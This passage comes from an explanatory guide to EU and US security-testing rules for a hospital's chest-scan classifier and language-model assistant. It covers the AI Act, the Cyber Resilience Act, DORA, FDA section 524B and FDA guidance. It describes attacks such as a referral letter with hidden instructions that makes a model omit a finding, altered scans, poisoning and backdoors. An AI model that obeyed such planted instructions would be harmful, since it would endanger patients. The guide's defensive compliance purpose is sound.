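The hospital's language-model supplier may have separate duties. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and sets stricter rules for those that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Many leading models probably exceed that threshold.

Article 55 requires the providers of these models to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or society. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. An adversarial test might examine whether a model helps attackers break into computer systems. The supplier could meet Article 55 without testing whether a referral letter can make the model leave a finding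 out of one patient's summary.

The hospital may not see the results either. The Act requires suppliers to give companies that build on their models certain information, including technical details needed for integration, but not adversarial-test results. Those go in the documentation the supplier keeps for authorities. If the hospital's assistant is part of a high-risk system, however, the Act requires a written agreement with the supplier on the information and technical access the hospital needs. The hospital should use that agreement to ask for injection-test results and notice of model changes.

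The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the Parliament's timeline. Suppliers can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, which can help them demonstrate compliance but gives them no presumption of conformity.

The Commission can formally request information from a supplier, including its record of adversarial testing. If the answer is inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine suppliers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, including for false answers. A request for information is not a finding that the supplier broke the law, and the absence of a public request doesn't mean that anyone has examined and approved the model.

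### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, from connected toys to password managers. It requires manufacturers to carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of their products' security. The Act sets no fixed interval for these, so a manufacturer has to choose one that suits the product and be able to justify it. The main requirements apply from December 2027.

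Manufacturers already have to report severe security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. As Mondaq explains, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about either, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Developers usually need far longer to understand a prompt-injection attack, so a manufacturer would need to decide in advance who can send a warning before the investigation is complete.

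Authorities treat a high-risk AI system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its declaration of conformity shows that it reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. The manufacturer must still consider attacks such as poisoning and altered inputs in its risk assessment, so conventional testing alone would not be a safe basis for the declaration.

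The hospital can't use this route for its classifier, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which have their own safety law. The Act also doesn't cover the messaging tool that hospital staff wrote for internal use, since nobody sells it. If the hospital replaced that tool with a commercial product, the seller would have to test it regularly and report exploited weaknesses, and the hospital could ask for the test results before buying.

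The standards for this law are also late. Seventeen drafts were open for comment in the summer of 2026, and the first European standard supporting the law appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. As with the AI Act, following a draft gives no presumption of conformity.

### Threat-led tests of financial firms

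EU law is much more specific about testing in finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires all but the smallest financial firms to test the systems that support their critical or important functions at least once a year. Certain firms, selected by authorities, must also carry out a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years.

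A threat-led penetration test is closer to red teaming than to an ordinary penetration test. Specialists first study who might attack the firm and how. The firm proposes a scope and the authority approves it. Testers then imitate those attackers on live systems for at least 12 weeks, while most of the firm's staff don't know about the test. Afterwards the firm gives the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs, and the authority confirms in writing that the test met the rules.

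DORA addresses several weaknesses in voluntary testing. A firm can't choose a very narrow scope on its own or keep the results from its supervisor. If it uses its own staff as testers, it must bring in outsiders for every third test, and the specialists who study the threats must always be external. The AI Act contains no comparable testing schedule or rules on who may attack a high-risk system.

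A threat-led penetration test under DORA may reveal little about a firm's models. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications, an Annex III use that comes under the AI Act's high-risk rules in December 2027. The testers might reach the payment system through a stolen password and never send the model an altered application. DORA doesn't separately require testers to try evasion or poisoning. The bank would need to ask for the scope to include those attacks or test the model separately, and it shouldn't offer a successful DORA test as proof that the model meets Article 15 of the AI Act.

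A hospital could voluntarily borrow parts of this approach, such as having someone outside the project approve the scope and sending the repair plan to its board. Twelve weeks of attacks on live clinical systems would be much harder to justify.

### How far the drafts clear up the law

In a legal analysis, Nolte and colleagues argue that the robustness and cybersecurity provisions in Articles 15 and 55 of the EU AI Act have gaps that make them hard to apply. They read robustness as covering unintended disruptions and cybersecurity as covering deliberate ones, but the Act's list of definitions includes neither term.

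Robustness and cybersecurity can be hard to separate in practice. A dark band across a scan could come from a faulty machine or from an attacker, and the classifier makes the same mistake either way. Article 15 of the EU AI Act asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and for consistent performance over the system's life, without explaining how much variation is acceptable. The sentence that tells the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness doesn't mention cybersecurity. Article 55 requires cybersecurity for the largest general-purpose models but leaves out robustness.

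The draft standard from CEN and CENELEC would settle some of the vocabulary. It defines cybersecurity for AI systems in terms of malicious attempts to exploit vulnerabilities, and leaves requirements unrelated to cybersecurity to other standards. A provider could then classify the dark band as a robustness problem if a machine caused it and a cybersecurity problem if an attacker did. But the definition refers to "malicious third parties", whereas the introduction keeps the Act's phrase, "unauthorized third parties". The clerk with a valid login may be malicious but authorised, so the draft leaves the status of insiders uncertain.

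It also seems unlikely to settle what "appropriate" means. CEN and CENELEC promise objective criteria for judging whether a measure achieves its goal, and the full text may contain some. But acceptance criteria get only a few paragraphs, which are more likely to describe how a provider should set a limit than to supply one. ETSI's standard contains no pass marks.

It is reasonable to omit numerical pass marks because the acceptable attack success rate depends on the harm, and attack methods change faster than standards do. But without pass marks, two notified bodies could reach different conclusions about the same classifier. Setting them in advance and giving the medical reasons for them would help a provider defend its results.

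The standards will shape how authorities read such vague words, so it also matters who can see and influence them. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A small hospital currently has to pay DIN at least €149.80 to read the draft that may decide how an assessor judges its classifier. That is much less than 30 tester-days cost, but it still keeps many doctors and patients from reading the draft.

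## What United States regulators ask to see

In the United States, the testing rules for a machine-learning product depend mainly on what the product is for. Medical devices are the clearest case. The maker of a connected device must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the device is secure before selling it, and the agency recommends including a penetration test. If the hospital wanted to license its chest-scan classifier to American hospitals, it would be a device manufacturer and would probably file a 510(k), an application showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

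### What section 524B requires

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect on 29 March 2023. It covers a "cyber device", which has three features:

- it contains software that the maker validated, installed or authorised;
- it can connect to the internet;
- it has technical characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets the second feature broadly. A USB port is enough, because someone could use it to connect the device even if the maker never intended that. The classifier would qualify because it receives scans over a hospital network.

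The duties fall on whoever applies to market the device, so a hospital that only buys devices has none under this section. The applicant must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for handling and disclosing reports from outsiders;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure;
- release updates for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular, justified cycle, and for critical ones as soon as possible;
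- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device.

Failing to maintain the processes or release the updates is a prohibited act under federal law. None of the four duties mentions a penetration test.

How quickly the hospital must release an update depends on the risk to patients. A vulnerability is critical if it could cause an "uncontrolled" risk, meaning that the remaining risk of patient harm is unacceptably high. Suppose a researcher shows that cropping a scan hides an abnormality from the classifier. The hospital could probably justify waiting for the next regular update if a radiologist reads every scan anyway, but probably not if its customers rely on the classifier to clear scans without a radiologist.

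The law's terms suit ordinary software better than machine-learning models. FDA describes a patch or update as a change to the device's code that addresses a cyber risk. Retraining the classifier changes its parameters but may leave the code untouched, so it is unclear whether retraining alone would count as a patch or update. The hospital should record such repairs the same way it records code changes.

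### What FDA recommends on testing

FDA's guidance of 3 February 2026 explains how a maker can meet these duties. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, while "must" refers to a law or regulation. The sources have different legal force:

| Source | Force | What it asks for on security testing |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding | Reasonable assurance of security, with no particular test named |
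| FDA's quality-system regulation | Binding | Procedures to verify and validate the design, with no penetration test named |
| February 2026 guidance | Recommendation | Vulnerability and penetration testing, with the reports in the application |
| January 2025 draft on AI devices | Proposed recommendation | An explanation of how the tests address the model's risks |

A maker can use another approach if it satisfies the law, but ignoring the recommendations could prevent clearance. FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. The agency could ask for more test data. If those were inadequate, it would probably find the software not substantially equivalent to the older product, and the maker could not sell it under that 510(k).

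The guidance recommends four kinds of test. Two check that the maker implemented its security requirements and that its controls work against the threats in its threat model. The third, vulnerability testing, covers a long list of activities, including:

- sending malformed or unexpected inputs, known as fuzz testing;
- mapping every way into and out of the system;
- combining several weaknesses into one attack;
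- scanning for known vulnerabilities;
- examining the code and its components, including a search for built-in or easily guessed passwords.

The fourth is penetration testing. The report should state the testers' independence and expertise, the scope, the duration, the methods and the results. If an outside company did the work, the maker should submit that company's original report, which makes it harder to leave out unfavorable findings.

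FDA also wants the maker's assessment of each finding, including its reasons for leaving any unrepaired. If the maker postpones a repair to a later release, it should give the expected date, say whether devices sold in the meantime will get the update, and estimate how long the update will take to reach them.

The testing section sets no minimum number of tester-days and no pass mark. It suggests standards for software and industrial systems in general, but names no catalogue of attacks on models. A penetration test of the classifier's server could therefore fit the wording even if the testers never gave the classifier an altered scan.

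FDA's approach to threats is more useful to the hospital. The agency recommends that makers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or resend data, so the hospital's threat model should also include an intruder who changes scans on their way from the scanner. The application should explain how the maker would prevent harm to many patients at once. For the classifier, the most serious example might be a tampered update sent to every customer.

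FDA says that makers can't estimate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling, so they should assess how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness. The hospital's attack success rates are useful evidence of how easy that is. A 15% success rate for a malicious letter measures how often the letter works when someone sends it, but not how likely anyone is to send one.

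FDA recommends that testing continue after release at intervals that match the risk, and gives "annually" as an example. Section 524B requires a plan, but FDA only recommends that the plan include periodic security testing.

FDA also recommends tracking three measures: the share of known vulnerabilities that the maker has patched, the average time from discovery to patch, and the average time from a patch's release to its installation on all devices in use. In the earlier invented example, developers repaired 12 of 20 findings, so the first measure would be 60%. The third would show whether customers were still using a vulnerable classifier after the hospital had repaired it.

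### The AI threats in the 2025 draft

The February guidance contains little about attacks specific to models. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft issued in January 2025, partly fills this gap by listing seven threats. It suggests example controls for some threats individually and for others as a group, but doesn't prescribe a separate test for each. The last column of the table below matches the threats to evidence the hospital could provide.

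| Threat in the draft | Controls that FDA suggests | Evidence from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Authenticate and clean the data, look for anomalies | Tests with planted scans |
| Model inversion or stealing | Differential privacy, watermarks | Extraction tests, plus an inversion test not yet in the plan |
| Model evasion | Adversarial training, strict input checks | Tests with altered scans |
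| Data leakage | Access controls, encryption, removal of patients' identities | Membership-inference and conventional tests |
| Deliberate overfitting, which makes a model cope badly with new data | Data authentication, performance monitoring | Accuracy on scans from outside the training data |
| Model bias | Data authentication, performance monitoring | Error rates for different groups of patients, with and without planted data |
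| Performance drift | Performance monitoring | Radiologists' rereading of a sample of scans |

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a model, usually by adding random noise during training. A watermark is a hidden mark that helps an owner prove a copied model is theirs. It doesn't prevent copying, so it can't replace a query limit or an extraction test.

Overfitting, bias and drift often occur without an attacker. FDA includes them because someone could cause them deliberately, for example by gradually changing the data that a classifier receives. This gives the hospital a reason to share its monitoring results with its security team.

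Neither FDA's list of seven threats nor the EU's list includes prompt injection. A maker that tested only the listed threats could overlook the referral letter with hidden instructions. FDA presents its list as examples, so the hospital should add prompt injection to its own threat model if the device includes a language model.

For the application, the draft recommends four kinds of evidence:

- any AI-specific additions to the threat model, risk assessment and labelling;
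- an explanation of how the security tests address the model's risks, with fuzz testing and penetration testing as the minimum;
- at least one diagram and description of how an attack on the AI part could affect the device's safety or effectiveness;
- a description of the controls that protect data and prevent leaks.

Neither of the two minimum tests necessarily covers evasion. A fuzz test might send the classifier a scan file with an impossible width to see whether the software crashes. An altered scan is a valid file that produces the wrong answer, so finding one takes the separate searches described earlier. The most valuable part of the draft is therefore the explanation it requests, because a maker that never tried altered scans would have to justify leaving them out.

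FDA also asks makers who use adversarial training or differential privacy to explain how they manage the trade-offs, including any loss of accuracy. The hospital would need to report how many ordinary abnormalities the hardened classifier misses and how many attacks it resists.

The draft has no legal force, and the final version may differ. FDA still marked it as a draft on its website in July 2026 and had not given it high priority. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* does not include it on the A-list of final guidance, and MedTech Dive reported that it was on the B-list, which FDA would complete if resources allowed. The hospital can use the draft to plan its tests, but should check for a final version before applying.

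### The test documents for the hospital product

Most of the evidence in an application would come from the file the hospital already keeps. The table covers the testing documents and the records needed to interpret them.

| Document | Status | Content for the hospital product |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for vulnerabilities after sale | Required by section 524B | Disclosure policy, sources to monitor, update timetable and yearly test |
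| Software bill of materials | Required by section 524B | Every software component, with its support status and end date as FDA recommends |
| Threat model and risk assessment | Recommended | Altered scans, the contractor, stolen passwords and a hostile network |
| Tests of requirements and controls | Recommended | Proof that a stolen password alone can't replace the model file |
| Vulnerability test results | Recommended | Malformed scan files, component scans and combined attacks |
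| Penetration test report | Recommended | Testers, scope, days, methods and every finding |
| Assessment of unresolved findings | Recommended | The reason for each delay and the planned repair |
| Explanation of AI-specific testing | Recommended in the draft | Results for evasion, poisoning, extraction and privacy |

The bill of materials must list software components. The hospital should add the downloaded model it built the classifier on, along with the file's hash, because that model could carry a backdoor even if every library is sound. FDA also recommends making the documents traceable to one another so that a reviewer can follow a threat through to its test. The evidence file's cross-references already provide this traceability.

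The language model needs the same kind of evidence if its summaries meet the legal definition of a device function. Even if they don't, the hospital can't ignore it, because FDA asks makers to consider non-device functions that could affect the device. A compromised language model on the same system might change or hide the classifier's result.

Applications that include a generative model have little precedent. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In August, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that asks for comments and sets no rules. Its main proposal, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), is to assess these devices somewhat as hospitals assess clinicians. A maker would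 first test the device's clinical knowledge, communication and safety behaviour, then confirm its performance in real or realistic conditions.

The paper also proposes judging risk by what the device does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A summary that a doctor reads would rank lower on the first scale than an assistant that sends messages on its own, which fits the earlier advice to limit the assistant's tools. But a model could do very well on a test of clinical knowledge and still obey a hidden instruction in a letter, so a competency test would need to include attacks to be a useful measure of security.

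The paper's 26 questions for comment cover "foundation model device master files", according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). A device master file lets a supplier give FDA confidential information that a device maker can refer to without seeing it. The language-model supplier could submit its adversarial-test results this way. This could help with a problem the hospital also faces in Europe, where its supplier may not share those results. The hospital would still have to test its own letters and tools.

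### Updating the model after approval

A predetermined change control plan describes changes that a maker expects to make after a device goes on sale. If FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance for AI devices, issued in August of that year. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, covers an earlier edition and describes three parts. Here is how the hospital might fill them in for the classifier, with invented details:

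| Part of the plan | Content for the classifier |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain every six months on newly labelled scans, with the same architecture, inputs and intended use |
| Method for developing, checking and releasing them | Verify the source of the new scans, measure accuracy, search for altered scans that fool the new classifier, repeat the extraction and privacy tests, and release only if every result meets its pass mark |
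| Assessment of their impact | Weigh better performance on recent scans against the risk of poisoned data and new weak points |

The security tests belong in the second part because FDA would not review each retrained classifier before its release. If the plan covered only accuracy, the hospital could follow it exactly and still send its customers a classifier that was easier to fool.

If a retrained classifier missed a pass mark, the hospital would have to keep using the old version while it found the cause. It couldn't lower the pass mark and still claim to be following the authorised plan. A change outside the plan, such as accepting scans of another body part, would need a separate decision on whether to file a new application.

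This approach suits a replacement language model poorly, because the hospital can describe its own retraining in advance but may know almost nothing about the supplier's next model. Generative devices can also change through their prompts, guardrails and user interface, according to Mondaq's account of the discussion paper. The hospital could plan minor changes to its prompt and specify the injection tests for each one. A plan that accepted any future model from the supplier would be much harder to justify.

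The February guidance has a weakness in how it treats updates that do need a new application. FDA lists algorithm changes that leave the architecture, software structure and connectivity alone among the changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity. For these, the maker must still supply the bill of materials and an up-to-date plan, but instead of the full security documentation it can state whether the device has critical vulnerabilities and how it fixed any earlier ones.

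Retraining a classifier could easily fit that description, yet it can introduce a backdoor or make altered scans more effective at fooling it. FDA can still ask for more, because it says only that such changes are "in general" unlikely to matter, and it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change. The hospital should submit the new attack results without being asked, because a reviewer who sees only "algorithm change" may have no reason to request them.

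### Products that are not medical devices

No general federal rule appears to require penetration testing of machine-learning products. A company that sells a model for sorting job applications, for example, has no equivalent of section 524B to follow. Sector rules or customer contracts may still require a test, so the seller has to check each market separately.

NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, offers a voluntary alternative. It applies the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used set of security goals, to protecting AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The first is the most relevant to the hospital product. A hospital that already organises its security around the framework could use the profile to find gaps, such as an inventory that lists servers but not models.

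The profile organises security work but doesn't certify that a product resists attack, so a company could adopt it and still run weak tests. A customer who wants a penetration test should put the scope, the attacks and the retesting terms in the contract instead of asking only for "alignment with NIST".

Some states, such as Illinois with SB 315, have turned to audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. SB 315's audit provisions would not apply to the hospital for building a chest-scan classifier or renting a language model, but they could apply to its supplier.

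An audit also differs from a penetration test because it doesn't have to include an attack on the model. An auditor can simply check whether the developer followed its own safety procedures. If the hospital's supplier offers an audit report as evidence of security, the hospital should ask whether anyone attacked the model with instructions hidden in documents. If nobody did, the report is little help in judging what a referral letter could make the assistant do.
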